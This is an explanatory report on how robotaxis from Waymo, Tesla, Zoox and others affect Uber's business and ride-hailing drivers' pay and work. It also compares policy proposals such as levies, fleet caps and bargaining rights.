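Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in November 2026 and was giving more than 500,000 rides a week in 14 American cities, according to the Bloomberg report that Slashdot quotes. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) counts 15 cities, plus another 15 that Waymo lists as "up next". In February, Waymo served six metropolitan areas. It has not announced a new city with Uber since the two companies launched in Atlanta in June 2025.

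Uber expects to have 700 driverless cars on its app by the end of the year, many of them Waymo's. Waymo's entire fleet is almost six times as large. But across its whole business, including deliveries, Uber handles more than 600 trips for each Waymo ride, according to secwatch.observer's figures.

Waymo's ride total may also be a warning sign, because the company was already giving more than half a million rides a week in April. If the total has barely changed since then, Waymo has been adding cars and cities faster than riders, and each car now averages about 18 rides a day. That would support Uber's argument, since 18 is only just above the break-even point in the earlier example. But "more than 500,000" could equally be an old round number, with the current total well above it.

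Waymo can afford to wait for riders. It raised $16 billion in February at a valuation of $126 billion, and in October it borrowed $5 billion, its first loan. Hong reports that the Alphabet division containing Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, the combined $21 billion would cover the whole division's losses for about two and a half years, even without more money from Alphabet.

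But the losses could eventually bring Waymo back to Uber. The division's revenue was only $372 million. At $20 a ride, half a million rides a week would bring in about $130 million a quarter. Alphabet's shareholders are already uneasy about its spending, and the company lost $482 billion in market value on 29 October, mainly because of worries about its search business. If shareholders press Waymo to reduce its losses, filling idle cars through Uber would be one of the quicker ways to do so.

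### Tesla, Zoox and Lyft

Tesla began a limited robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, more than five years after Elon Musk promised that it would quickly overtake Waymo (Fortune, 2025). A year later, the service still operated in only a few Texas markets, according to *The Mobility Stack*, a survey report from the investment bank William Blair (Schackart, Brenczewski and Whitney, 2026).

Tesla could expand much faster if its software became good enough. It built about 1.65 million cars in 2025, so it makes roughly as many cars in a day as Waymo has in its fleet. Tesla also has its own app and makes its own driving system, so it doesn't need Uber's orders or investment. It might still want Uber's riders if it built more robotaxis than its own customers could fill.

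Travis Kalanick, Uber's co-founder and former chief executive, thinks Waymo is "obviously" ahead of Tesla, according to Electrek's *Former Uber CEO says Waymo ‘obviously’ ahead of Tesla in robotaxi race*. He says Waymo's main challenges are manufacturing and scale, while Tesla needs a breakthrough like ChatGPT. Kalanick has started his own robotics company, so he isn't neutral, but his description of each company's weakness fits what they have done so far.

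Amazon's Zoox supports Uber's prediction better. It has its own app and a wealthy parent, but it still put its cars on Uber in November. However, Zoox is much smaller than Waymo, which also used Uber more when it was small. Whether Zoox stays on Uber once it has thousands of cars will be stronger evidence.

Lyft also wants to connect robotaxis with riders. In September 2025, it announced an agreement to look after Waymo's cars in Nashville. Riders would book through Waymo's app at first, and later through Lyft's as well, so Lyft can earn money from the fleet even when riders use Waymo's app. Uber could offer Waymo similar terms after 2028, but it would give up its direct relationship with those riders and be left looking after the cars.

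### Has Waymo taken Uber's riders?

In August, Uber said its "category share" in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix was higher than a year earlier, both across each city and within the areas where robotaxis operate. If Uber is gaining share where Waymo has been established longest, the threat may be smaller than investors fear.

Uber didn't define the category, and the result could reverse depending on how it is defined. The table illustrates this with a hypothetical city where Waymo grows quickly and Uber takes some of Lyft's customers.

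| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Uber rides | 55 | 58 |
| Lyft rides | 22 | 19 |
| Waymo rides | 23 | 38 |
| Uber's share, counting Waymo | 55% | 50% |
| Uber's share, leaving Waymo out | 71% | 75% |

Uber probably counted Waymo when it measured market share. In the sentence before its claim about share, it said robotaxis were likely to bring growth to "the entire category", which makes little sense unless the category includes them. It would also be odd to leave out robotaxis when measuring share in the areas where they operate. But Uber published no percentages and did not say whether it was measuring trips or spending.

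Uber's comparison also begins in mid-2025, after its share had already fallen. YipitData estimated that within Waymo's San Francisco service area, Uber's share fell from 66% in August 2023 to 55% in November 2024, while Lyft's fell from 34% to 22% and Waymo's rose from zero to 22%. Uber could have gained a few points since mid-2025 and still be well below its share before Waymo arrived.

National surveys can't settle whether robotaxi companies need Uber's app. Schackart and colleagues found in 2026 that 72% of monthly riders used Uber most often and 16% used Lyft. They surveyed only 282 such riders across the country, so the result is almost no help in judging San Francisco. Their published results list only Uber, Lyft and two smaller taxi apps by name, and group the remaining 2% under "other".

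The same survey shows how unreliable people's answers about robotaxis can be. More than half of those who had used a ride service in the past year said they had ridden in a driverless car. Of these, 46% named Tesla, but Schackart and colleagues suspect that most meant the driver-assistance system in ordinary Teslas. They consider the other answers a good guide, but 31% named WeRide, whose rides on Uber have been in the Gulf, and it is hard to believe that so many respondents had tried one.

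### Cheaper rides and football fans

Uber also said that its trips grew much faster in Los Angeles and San Francisco than in the rest of the country. This is good evidence that Waymo hasn't stopped Uber from growing there, but much weaker evidence that robotaxis help Uber, because Uber had cut prices more in both cities than in most other places.

Krishnamurthy linked the growth to those lower prices. On Uber's August call, he said Uber was putting its savings from California's new insurance law back into the market. Gridwise found that fares rose, but it averaged Uber and Lyft fares across the western United States, so both accounts could be right.

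Lower insurance costs can explain why Uber had more trips, but they don't fully explain its higher share, since Lyft benefits from the same law. Uber may have passed on more of the saving, or Lyft may have lost more customers to Waymo. Competition from Waymo may also have been one reason Uber cut prices instead of keeping the money.

The football World Cup probably also helped Uber. Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area hosted matches in June 2026, and Uber says more than 8 million tourists took its rides across the host cities. Visitors are likely to choose the app they use at home, which would raise Uber's share for a few weeks. Phoenix hosted no matches, so the World Cup can't explain Uber's share there.

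A fairer test would compare San Francisco with a city such as Fresno, which has the same Californian insurance rules but no robotaxis or World Cup matches. If Uber's trips grew just as fast there after similar price cuts, Waymo probably did little to help or hurt Uber's growth. Uber has the data for this comparison but hasn't published it.

### How much could Uber lose?

Krishnamurthy's main reassurance is that Uber earns only a quarter of its US profits in its 20 largest US cities. If Waymo took a third of Uber's profits in those cities, Uber would lose about 8% of its US profits.

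Waymo could reach most of those cities soon, since it serves 15 cities and plans to enter 15 more. But Uber is growing about 1.5 times as fast in suburbs and sparser areas, where it also earns higher margins. Fewer than 10% of eligible people in Uber's sparse US markets used it in the past year, compared with more than half in dense ones. Robotaxis will probably reach sparse areas last, because they would drive more empty miles there.

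Uber's business as a whole shows little sign of damage so far. Its ride bookings rose 18% in the third quarter, though Szumski expects that growth to slow in the long term. Many Uber customers also have a financial reason to stay. In the William Blair survey, 78% of people who mainly used Uber for rides said they belonged to Uber One, its paid membership scheme, which offers benefits on rides and meals.

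Krishnamurthy's figures are less reassuring if Waymo starts a price war. Suppose Uber had to cut fares by 5% in the 20 largest cities to keep its customers, and paid for the cut itself. Those cities bring in $30 of every $100 of US bookings, so the cut would cost $1.50. If Uber's US margin is close to the 7.6% it reported for rides worldwide, that is about a fifth of its US profit. Uber would lose less than half as much by giving up a third of its profits in those cities to Waymo. It could recover some of the money by paying drivers less, but if too many stopped driving, customers would wait longer and have more reason to try Waymo.

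## What happens to drivers' work when robotaxis arrive?

A record 10.2 million drivers and couriers earned over $25 billion through Uber in the second quarter of 2026. That is roughly $190 a week each before expenses, but the average combines full-time drivers in Chicago with people who deliver a few meals a month in São Paulo. Uber doesn't publish separate earnings for drivers and couriers. If rides made up half of what customers spent, and drivers everywhere got the same share of the fare as in the United States, drivers would have earned about $17 billion and couriers about $8 billion.

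Robotaxis compete directly with drivers, not couriers, but many people do both jobs. Khosrowshahi said on Uber's August call that motorcyclists in Brazil switch between carrying passengers and food, and that Uber had lost rides there because delivery companies were competing for the same people. Drivers who lose passengers to robotaxis could turn to deliveries, leaving less work for each courier.

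### A city with 100,000 rides a day

Suppose people in a city take 100,000 rides a day, all with human drivers. Each driver gives two rides an hour at $12 each, earning $24 an hour. Robotaxis then start giving 15,000 rides a day. The table shows what could happen to the drivers.

| | Rides with drivers | Hours worked | Hourly pay | Drivers' total pay per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before robotaxis | 100,000 | 50,000 | $24.00 | $1.20 million |
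| Drivers work the same hours | 85,000 | 50,000 | $20.40 | $1.02 million |
| Some leave, and pay recovers halfway | 85,000 | 45,900 | $22.20 | $1.02 million |
| More leave, until pay recovers fully | 85,000 | 42,500 | $24.00 | $1.02 million |
| People take 15,000 extra rides | 100,000 | 50,000 | $24.00 | $1.20 million |

Drivers as a group lose 15% of their income unless people take more rides. Hourly pay may not reflect this loss, because if enough drivers leave, the others earn as much per hour as before and the whole loss falls on those who left. How much they suffer depends on what other work they can find.

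Drivers who stay can also lose a larger share of their take-home pay than of their gross pay, because car payments and insurance don't fall when they give fewer rides. Suppose a driver earns $12 a ride before expenses, fuel and wear cost $3 a ride, and car payments and insurance cost $4 an hour. If the driver goes from two rides an hour to 1.7, gross pay falls 15%, but take-home pay falls 19%, from $14 an hour to $11.30.

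A 15% share is realistic for some cities, although robotaxis still provide well under 1% of Uber's trips worldwide. *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* (Darth Sahara, 2026) cites YipitData estimates that robotaxis already had 15% of ride-hailing spending in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16% in Phoenix. Their share of rides could be lower if Waymo's fares were above average.

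Some evidence suggests that robotaxis lead people to take more rides. On one ride-hailing platform, chance largely determined which of the customers who asked for a robotaxi got one. Those who got one took 23.2% more rides a week afterwards and did not cut back on rides with human drivers. But some of that increase may be due to novelty, and it came from people who already wanted to try a robotaxi.

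### When robotaxis take the quiet hours

Robotaxis are unlikely to take the same share of rides at every hour, because their high fixed costs make it hard for them to meet peak demand. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Shared Roadways Platforms and Benefits Integrating Autonomous Travel Choices* (2026) also argues this.

The smaller city in the earlier fleet example shows what that would mean for drivers. Demand there reaches 2,000 rides an hour during four rush hours. Without robotaxis, drivers give 17,000 rides a day, and the city needs 1,000 drivers at its busiest. A fleet of 300 robotaxis can give 600 rides an hour, which covers all demand outside the rush hours. That leaves drivers with 5,600 rides a day, all during the rush hours, when the city still needs 700 drivers. Their rides fall by two-thirds, but the number of drivers needed at the peak falls by only 30%.

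Someone who used to drive ten hours a day for $240 would now have four hours of work, worth $96, probably split between morning and evening. A $20 daily car payment would take 21% of that income instead of 8%. Many drivers would decide it wasn't worth going out, so Uber might have to pay more. At $30 an hour, they would earn $120 for the four hours. Average hourly pay would be higher than before, but few people could make a living from it. The work would suit someone with another job and a car already paid for.

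Uber's software assigns each ride, so the company can influence how work is split between drivers and robotaxis. A study described in UCLA Anderson Review, a research magazine, suggests that adding self-driving cars to a fleet needn't harm drivers and might help them, depending on how the platform assigns rides. If Uber sent a robotaxi whenever one was free, drivers would wait longer between rides. If it sent the driver who had waited longest, more of the expensive robotaxis would sit idle. Uber has a stronger reason to favour robotaxis when it owns them or has guaranteed their income.

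### Pay in five American cities

The most detailed figures on drivers in American cities with robotaxis come from Gridwise Analytics (2026), which uses the records of drivers who track their work in its app. In the last quarter of 2025, drivers in five of these cities (Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco) gave 5.3% fewer rides per hour than a year earlier, compared with 2.6% fewer nationwide. The fall was almost 10% in Los Angeles.

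The table shows the change in hourly pay over the same year, from The Rideshare Guy's *Gridwise Data Shows AVs Starting to Bite Into Human Rideshare*, and the change in the share of the fare that platforms keep over two years, from Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*. Gridwise found that hourly pay fell in only three of the five cities, so it evidently didn't fall in the two marked with a dash.

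| | Hourly pay, year to late 2025 | Platforms' fee rate, spring 2024 to spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | −3.7% | −3.3% |
| San Francisco | −1.7% | −46.3% |
| Phoenix | −0.4% | −12.9% |
| Austin | – | −18.4% |
| Atlanta | – | −28.7% |
| Nationwide (fee rate excludes the five cities) | +1.8% | +6.9% |

Hourly pay in Los Angeles did 5.5 percentage points worse than nationwide, a difference of about $1.30 for someone earning $24 an hour. Drivers there gave almost 10% fewer rides per hour but lost only 3.7% of their hourly pay, so they must have earned roughly 7% more per ride. Uber and Lyft may have paid more for each ride, or robotaxis may have taken mostly short trips and left drivers with longer, better-paid ones.

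Drivers' pay fell in the three cities where people book Waymos mainly through Waymo's own app, but not in Austin or Atlanta, where people book them through Uber. That could mean drivers do better when one company manages both robotaxis and human-driven cars, since Uber can send robotaxis where drivers are scarce. But Waymo launched in Austin and Atlanta only in 2025, so its fleets there may have been too small to affect average pay.

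More recent figures from San Francisco look better for drivers. Between the second quarters of 2024 and 2026, the platforms' median fee fell from $3.10 to $1.64 a ride, while the median price riders paid stayed at $16.95. Drivers earned 16% more per quarter. Across the five cities, bonuses and incentives together rose from 91 cents to $1.61 a ride. At two rides an hour, that adds $1.40 to hourly pay, about as much as drivers in Los Angeles had lost relative to the country. Uber and Lyft seem to be giving up some of their fees to keep drivers in cities with robotaxis.

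The 16% rise doesn't necessarily mean driving in San Francisco has become a better job, because people can earn more per quarter by working longer. Gridwise's earlier analysis, *How Are Robotaxis Affecting Driver Pay in AV Cities?*, found that hourly pay in the city had fallen 6.9% while monthly earnings had risen 7.8%. If both figures describe the same typical driver, that person was working about 16% more hours. Average quarterly earnings would also rise if the people who drove least quit, even if the remaining drivers' earnings stayed the same.

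Drivers in Los Angeles have done worse. In October 2026, Tidmarsh reported in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* that drivers there had been working less and earning less overall since Waymo arrived, according to Gridwise's data. Robotaxis had about the same share of spending in both cities, but platforms had hardly reduced their fee rate in Los Angeles, which may partly explain why drivers did worse there. Gridwise cautions, however, that it can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes in each city.

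Gridwise's sample has its own weaknesses. People who install an app to track their earnings probably drive more than average, and drivers who quit disappear from the data. Robotaxi companies also chose these five cities for their own reasons, so drivers' work there might have changed differently than in the rest of the country even without robotaxis.

Economists in China have produced a better estimate of how robotaxis affect drivers' income. In Wuhan, where Baidu runs a large robotaxi service, they found that taxi drivers' daily income fell by an average of 10.9% in the short run. They used more than 200,000 daily observations of drivers and a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in income among less affected drivers from the change among more affected ones. This removes the effect of anything that changed for everyone, such as fuel prices. But the study covered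 ordinary taxi drivers, who can't count on Uber or Lyft to raise their bonuses, and its result is weak evidence about the long run.

### Robotaxis, fare cuts or too many drivers?

More drivers can reduce pay in the same way as robotaxis. In the example city, if drivers worked 10% more hours and there were no robotaxis, each would give 1.82 rides and earn $21.82 an hour, 9% less than before. The number of active Uber drivers reached another record in the second quarter of 2026. Rides per hour fell nationwide in 2025 even though most of the country had no robotaxis, most likely because there were more drivers. If the five cities would otherwise have followed the national trend, robotaxis and other local factors explain only about half of their 5.3% fall.

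In California, Uber used its insurance savings to cut fares. This attracted customers, who would have given drivers more work in 2026 and hidden some of the harm from robotaxis. But California's insurance reform can't explain why platforms' fee rates also fell by 18.4% in Austin and 28.7% in Atlanta. Competition from robotaxis seems a better explanation for those cities, although competition between Uber and Lyft could have had the same effect.

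Uber says robotaxis have helped its drivers. In June, Khosrowshahi said drivers in Austin and Atlanta were busier and "making more money" than those in cities without robotaxis, according to The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup*. He also said Uber was recruiting fewer drivers in those two cities, partly to protect the earnings of existing ones. An Uber spokesperson gave another reason, that more people were signing up without advertising.

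Uber does not appear to have published figures to support Khosrowshahi's claim, but it could well be true. If Uber recruits fewer people and drivers keep leaving as usual, the remaining drivers get more rides each, as in the row of the first table where pay recovers fully. No existing driver has to lose their job. The people who lose out are those who would have started driving for Uber but now can't find enough work to make it worthwhile, and they don't appear in any earnings data.

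Drivers' own accounts are much gloomier. In The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay*, some experienced drivers in Austin reported earning 30–40% less than a year earlier, and almost all of those interviewed blamed Waymo. But Waymo's 100 or so cars there in May 2025 probably gave only about 2,500 rides a day. That would be 30% of all rides only if people took about 8,300 Uber and Lyft rides a day across the whole metropolitan area, and they took far more than that. Robotaxis could have caused losses that large for drivers who worked mainly in the small central area Waymo served, but not for the average Austin driver.

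The Atlanta Rideshare Drivers Union also reports lower pay, fewer rides and longer waits since Waymo's launch in June 2025, according to Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026). Its evidence is anecdotes and screenshots members share in a WhatsApp group. Liza Ramsey of the union acknowledged that it has no combined data and that higher costs for fuel, insurance and repairs may also have contributed. Those costs reduce drivers' take-home pay but wouldn't explain longer waits for rides.

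### What Uber did to taxi drivers

Uber's own arrival is the closest US precedent. *Driving the Gig Economy*, by Abraham, Haltiwanger and colleagues, used tax records to follow taxi and limousine workers as ride apps spread from city to city. It found that low-earning taxi drivers became more likely to leave the industry after the apps arrived. *Drivers of Disruption?*, by Berger, Chen and Frey (2018), found that the hourly earnings of employed taxi drivers fell by about 10% where Uber launched, but did not find that their number fell.

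When Uber arrived, taxi drivers could switch to driving for it. NBER's *Rideshare Entry and Taxi Industry Employment* charts a rise from about 200,000 drivers in 2013 to more than 1.2 million in 2019. Abraham and colleagues also found that people who had lost other jobs were far more likely to start driving for ride apps than they had been to start driving taxis. Robotaxis would reduce the amount of driving work instead of moving it to another company. They could therefore hurt people who have never driven for Uber but would have turned to it after losing a job.

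Studies of pay changes suggest that drivers adjust their hours quickly. In *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate* (2023), Hall, Horton and Knoepfle examined what happened when Uber raised fares in American cities. Drivers earned more per hour at first, so they worked longer. They then spent a smaller share of their time carrying passengers, and within a couple of months their hourly pay returned to near its old level.

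Something similar happened to couriers in Seattle in 2024, when the city set minimum pay at 44 cents a minute plus 74 cents a mile, or $5 per delivery if that was more. A 20-minute, 3-mile delivery therefore had to pay at least $11.02. According to NBER's *Impact of Minimum Pay Rules on Gig Delivery Drivers*, base pay per delivery doubled, but couriers got fewer deliveries and smaller tips, and their monthly earnings did not rise.

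If the same process works in reverse, robotaxis will reduce drivers' hourly pay for a while and their total hours for much longer. The adjustment may be slower in this direction. People can start driving within days when pay rises, but someone with four years of car payments left may keep driving when pay is poor. Robotaxi fleets also keep growing, so pay could fall again before it recovers from the previous expansion.

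### Jobs in depots and control rooms

A Waymo representative conceded in July 2026 that robotaxis would mean job losses (Denning, *Robotaxi war is at full-throttle!*, 2026), but the cars also create work. *A Systems Perspective on AI-Driven Labor Transitions* (Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston, 2026) examines how automation divides up a taxi driver's tasks. Other people still have to clean and inspect the cars, help confused passengers and deal with breakdowns, but each of them can look after many cars.

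Lyft's fleet company, Flexdrive, planned to open a depot for Waymo's cars in Nashville in autumn 2026 and was hiring for 70 jobs, according to Ross (2026) in the Nashville Business Journal. *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* (Landymore, 2026) reports that former ride-hailing drivers were due to fill half of those jobs. Two workers at the existing Nashville depot said they preferred the work to driving, and one liked the regular hours. Lyft arranged the interviews, so it may have chosen its most satisfied employees.

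Lyft designed its new depot for hundreds of cars, Molla reports in *Lyft is building the infrastructure robotaxis can’t avoid*. Suppose it serves 300, each giving 28 rides a day. Human drivers giving two rides an hour would need 14 hours to match one car's daily rides, so the fleet would replace about 735 drivers working 40-hour weeks. The depot would employ 70 people. If the fleet had one remote assistant for every 20 cars, 15 hours a day, it would need about 39 more workers. The total would be about 109 jobs instead of 735, a reduction of 85%. If robotaxis led people to take more rides, the fleet would replace fewer drivers.

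Remote assistance may provide even fewer local jobs. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that it had about 70 assistants on duty at a time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, and that about half the assistants were in the Philippines.

A more detailed model gives a smaller reduction in jobs. *Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services* (Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston, 2024) modeled the costs of a taxi service and a robotaxi service using company documents, observations and interviews with 27 experts. It estimated that robotaxis would reduce frontline jobs by 57% to 76%, according to *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026). The remaining jobs would tend to pay more. For every 735 drivers, 176 to 316 jobs would remain, though they may need different skills or be in different places.

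Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, expects 9 million self-driving cars over 15 years to create more than 114,000 jobs, with about 190 workers needed for every 1,000 cars, Fortune (2026) reported. The 114,000 figure comes from applying that ratio to the 600,000 cars that companies would build and deploy in an average year, not to all 9 million. Once all 9 million were on the road, there would be only one of these jobs for every 79 cars.

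### How soon could most drivers be affected?

Forecasts differ by several years. S&P Global estimates that robotaxis may not overtake human drivers in the United States until about 2041, according to Gridwise Analytics. Mark Giarelli, an analyst at Morningstar, told KQED that self-driving cars would provide about half of ride-hailing in the United States and Canada in ten years.

Even Giarelli's forecast wouldn't necessarily mean fewer rides for drivers. If total rides doubled in the same ten years, drivers could lose half the market and still give as many rides as they do today. Rides would have to grow about 7% a year for that to happen, and Uber's trips worldwide, including deliveries, grew 18% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. But drivers in big cities could lose much of their work while those in suburbs and small towns gained work, and a driver in central Los Angeles can't easily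 move to where the new rides are.

The price of robotaxi rides will probably matter more than when robotaxis overtake drivers. In San Francisco, Waymo still cost about 12.7% more than Uber in a comparison by the price-tracking firm Obi, according to a *Weekly Roundup* from The Rideshare Guy. S&P Global thinks robotaxis will have to charge about $1 a mile to become profitable at scale, compared with about $3.25 for rides with human drivers. The robotaxi in the earlier worked example costs about $2.40 per passenger mile, so a $1 fare would require much cheaper cars, insurance and software. At that fare, a 5-mile ride would cost $5, less than half of what a driver now gets for a typical $20 ride. Drivers could not compete at that price and would be left with the rides robotaxis can't give or aren't available for.

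## What do Uber, drivers and lawmakers want done about drivers' work?

Khosrowshahi has said since at least January 2025 that robotaxis will displace drivers, but his forecasts of the timing have varied. That month he said displacement "is going to happen eventually", though not tomorrow (Shibu, 2025, *Uber's CEO Says Drivers Will Be Replaced By Robotaxis*). In September 2025 he expected Uber to have more drivers and couriers for another five to seven years, and displacement to become "a real issue" in 10 to 15 years. He thought people and machines would share the work for the next ten years.

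In February 2026, Uber CEO Dara Khosrowshahi said robots of some kind might provide most of Uber's trips in 15 to 20 years, according to *Uber CEO predicts most rides could be robot operated within 20 years* (Angelo, 2026). Three months later, in The Verge's *Dara Khosrowshahi on replacing Uber drivers — and himself — with AI*, he said he was "90% certain" that Uber would have more drivers in ten years than it has now. He didn't know whether that would be true in San Francisco or what to expect in 20 years.

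These forecasts can all be right, because he seems to count everyone who works through Uber worldwide, including couriers and shoppers. Buying Delivery Hero could add enough couriers to make the ten-year forecast come true even if fewer people drove passengers. So a driver in San Francisco can take little reassurance from it.

Uber was blunter in its policy paper *Unlocking the Promise of Autonomy* (2026), conceding that robotaxis could mean "less work for many drivers over the long run" and that new jobs in depots and remote operations probably wouldn't absorb most of them. It also estimated that one robotaxi in California does the work of about four drivers. That is plausible, since a car giving 28 rides a day does about 98 hours of a driver's work a week, or four drivers' work if each averages 25 hours. At that rate, 120,000 robotaxis would do the work of 480,000 people. That is less than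 5% of those who now drive or deliver for Uber, but a much larger share of drivers in the cities where the cars operate.

Uber has a commercial reason to be frank about lawmakers' concerns. Harry Hartfield, its director of autonomous vehicle policy, said the company couldn't get robotaxis into Chicago, Boston or New York without dealing with the difficult issues, according to Axios' *Uber tries a different playbook with robotaxi policy push* (2026). On Uber's August call, Khosrowshahi told analysts that some of those concerns were real, and he mentioned job loss first.

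Khosrowshahi told The Verge that drivers earn about $32 or $33 per "utilised hour" nationwide and that robotaxis probably wouldn't change the rate much. That rate excludes time spent waiting for rides, so it can stay the same while drivers earn less per hour online. At $32.50 per utilised hour, a driver who is busy 60% of the time earns $19.50 per hour online. If robotaxis reduced the busy time to 51%, the driver would earn $16.58 per hour online.

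### What other work does Uber offer?

Uber wants its drivers to have what it calls "multiple gigs". They can already deliver meals and groceries, and in 2026 Uber added a personal shopping service, in which a courier buys what the customer wants from a shop. In October 2025 it also began offering digital tasks through Uber AI Solutions. Angelo reports that workers can use their phones between rides to judge AI systems' answers, translate text and review content.

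Khosrowshahi says shopping can pay more per hour than driving, but Uber does not appear to have published how much shopping or digital tasks pay, or how much of either kind of work is available. Drivers earn about $17 billion a quarter, by the rough estimate in the previous section, so replacing even 5% of their earnings would take $3.4 billion of other work a year. Digital tasks also suit only some drivers, and AI companies may need fewer people for simple ones as their systems improve.

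Delivery is a more realistic alternative because Uber already has so much of it. In February, Khosrowshahi said he didn't expect AI to replace delivery and shopping work soon. But in August he told analysts on Uber's call that he was increasingly optimistic about drones, which he thought could bring dinner in 10 to 15 minutes. Uber also works with makers of pavement robots. Khosrowshahi acknowledged that drones will take time to become affordable, but drivers who switch to delivery may eventually see that work automated too.

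### Why self-employment matters

Large American employers usually have to give staff 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, and most of those laid off can claim unemployment insurance. British employees with two years' service are entitled to redundancy pay. Self-employed drivers generally get none of these protections. New York is a partial exception, because Uber agreed in 2023 to pay into the state's unemployment insurance fund for its drivers there.

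Even in New York, insurance may not help much, because drivers don't usually lose the whole job to robotaxis on a particular day. They can still log in but wait longer for each ride. New York City has passed a law on deactivation, the apps' term for cutting a driver off, and drivers rallied when Uber and Lyft sued to block it, according to The Rideshare Guy. The law can protect a driver's access to the app but can't guarantee rides.

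Benefits tied to time on trips can shrink faster than the number of trips. In California, a 2020 ballot measure called Proposition 22 kept drivers self-employed but gave some of them money towards health insurance. A driver who averages at least 15 hours a week on trips gets half the full amount, and one who averages at least 25 gets all of it. If robotaxis took 15% of every driver's trips, a driver who spent 26 hours a week on trips would drop to about 22 and lose half the subsidy. One who spent 17 hours would drop to about 14.5 and lose the half they had been getting.

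Uber adds that where benefits depend on fares, robotaxi companies have an incentive to start in the cities that protect drivers best, because replacing a driver saves the most money there. This argument serves Uber's interests, since it has long opposed higher labour costs, but the incentive is real. Lawmakers could weaken it by making robotaxi companies pay towards drivers' benefits too.

### What drivers' organisations are asking for

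Some unions want to keep robotaxis off the road and have had considerable success. In Massachusetts, the App Drivers Union represents more than 70,000 gig workers. *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the union and other labour groups persuaded the governor in 2026 to drop a provision that would have legalised driverless ride services. Mark Fagan, a transport consultant who teaches at Harvard, described unions as "a pretty substantial voting bloc". Robotaxi legislation has also stalled in New York, Virginia, Oregon and Minnesota, and Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026) credits union leaders with defeating bills in many states.

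In August 2026, the California branch of the Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, sued the state over its new rules for self-driving trucks, which the union said could eventually put around 400,000 people out of work (Bonk, 2026, *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*). Even if the Teamsters win, the ruling may not affect robotaxis.

Other labour campaigns have focused on winning bargaining rights, which drivers could use to claim a share of the savings. California's drivers gained the right to organise in 2026, in a political deal that also lowered the insurance Uber and Lyft must carry.

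Many drivers have more immediate worries than robotaxis. The Verge's interviewer, who takes an Uber to see Khosrowshahi every year, says the drivers always want to know how they will get paid more. One also wanted permission to pick up passengers in New York City on the way home to the suburbs. We can't tell from a few conversations how many drivers think robotaxis are no threat, but people who drive a few hours a week have less to lose. Uber says 61% of its drivers and couriers work fewer than 20 hours a week.

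### The case for letting robotaxis take the work

If robotaxis become cheaper than drivers, slowing their rollout costs riders money. In the earlier example, a busy robotaxi saves $3.74 on a $20 ride. The driver who loses that ride loses $11.50, but avoids about $3 in fuel and wear and gets half an hour back. If the driver can earn more than about $9.50 an hour doing something else, the $3.74 saving is larger than the driver's remaining loss.

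Many American drivers could probably find other work, though a driver with poor English or young children at home might not. Those who did could still lose money, while riders and robotaxi companies would get the savings. The calculation therefore supports both allowing robotaxis and compensating drivers. It doesn't apply everywhere yet, since Uber admits that robotaxis haven't made rides cheaper.

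Safety is a stronger reason not to wait, at least for companies with a record like Waymo's. Charles Allen, the Washington, DC, council member who wrote the city's robotaxi bill, told a July hearing that many people can't drive safely (Velazquez, 2026). He thought that robotaxis were coming anyway and that the city should decide when and on what conditions.

Robotaxis could also help people human drivers turn away. NOTUS's *D.C.’s Disabled Residents Have Dismal Transit Options. Would Waymo Help?* describes drivers refusing Claire Stanley because of her guide dog and cancelling most of the wheelchair-accessible rides Kelly Mack orders. The American Foundation for the Blind (2026) says about 17,000 people in the city have a vision disability, and it urged the D.C. Council to require accessible vehicles.

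An ordinary robotaxi could help Stanley as soon as it arrived, but it couldn't help a passenger who needs a wheelchair ramp. Allen's revised bill would have given companies until 2032 to start adding wheelchair-accessible cars, or less time if such a car entered service elsewhere sooner. Some passengers also need a driver to fold a wheelchair or help them to the door. Disability advocates in the city disagree about robotaxis partly for these reasons.

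### What would each measure do?

Washington, DC, came closest to combining several measures in one law. In November, Allen revised his bill to include bargaining rights, a levy, a fund for drivers and limits on fleets (Rogers, 2026, *DC Bill Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*). A council committee rejected the bill on 12 November (Bash, 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*), two days after he presented the new version.

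The table compares the main proposals. It uses Uber's estimate that one car replaces four drivers, and the earlier example of a robotaxi that gives 28 rides a day and drives 8 miles for each.

| Measure | Where | Status | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paid monitor in every robotaxi | Minneapolis | Proposed by September 2026 | Adds about $8 to the cost of a ride |
| Human drivers for at least 85% of a platform's rides | New Jersey | In draft in July 2026 | Limits robotaxis to 15% of Uber's rides and blocks driverless-only apps |
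| A levy of 7.5 cents a mile | Washington, DC | Failed in committee in November 2026 | Adds about 60 cents to the cost of a ride |
| A fund to retrain drivers | Washington, DC | Failed with the same bill | Raises about $1,000 per displaced driver over three years |
| At most 200 robotaxis per company and 800 in the city | Washington, DC | Failed with the same bill | Limits displacement to about 3,200 drivers |
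| Collective bargaining for drivers | California, Massachusetts and Washington, DC | Law in both states; failed in Washington, DC | Depends on what drivers negotiate |

Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles that Minneapolis is considering requiring* that the Minneapolis proposal would make companies pay "safety monitors" at least the minimum wage. At about $16 an hour, a monitor would cost $224 for a 14-hour day, more than twice the example car's profit of $105. The rule would probably keep robotaxis out of the city instead of creating many monitoring jobs.

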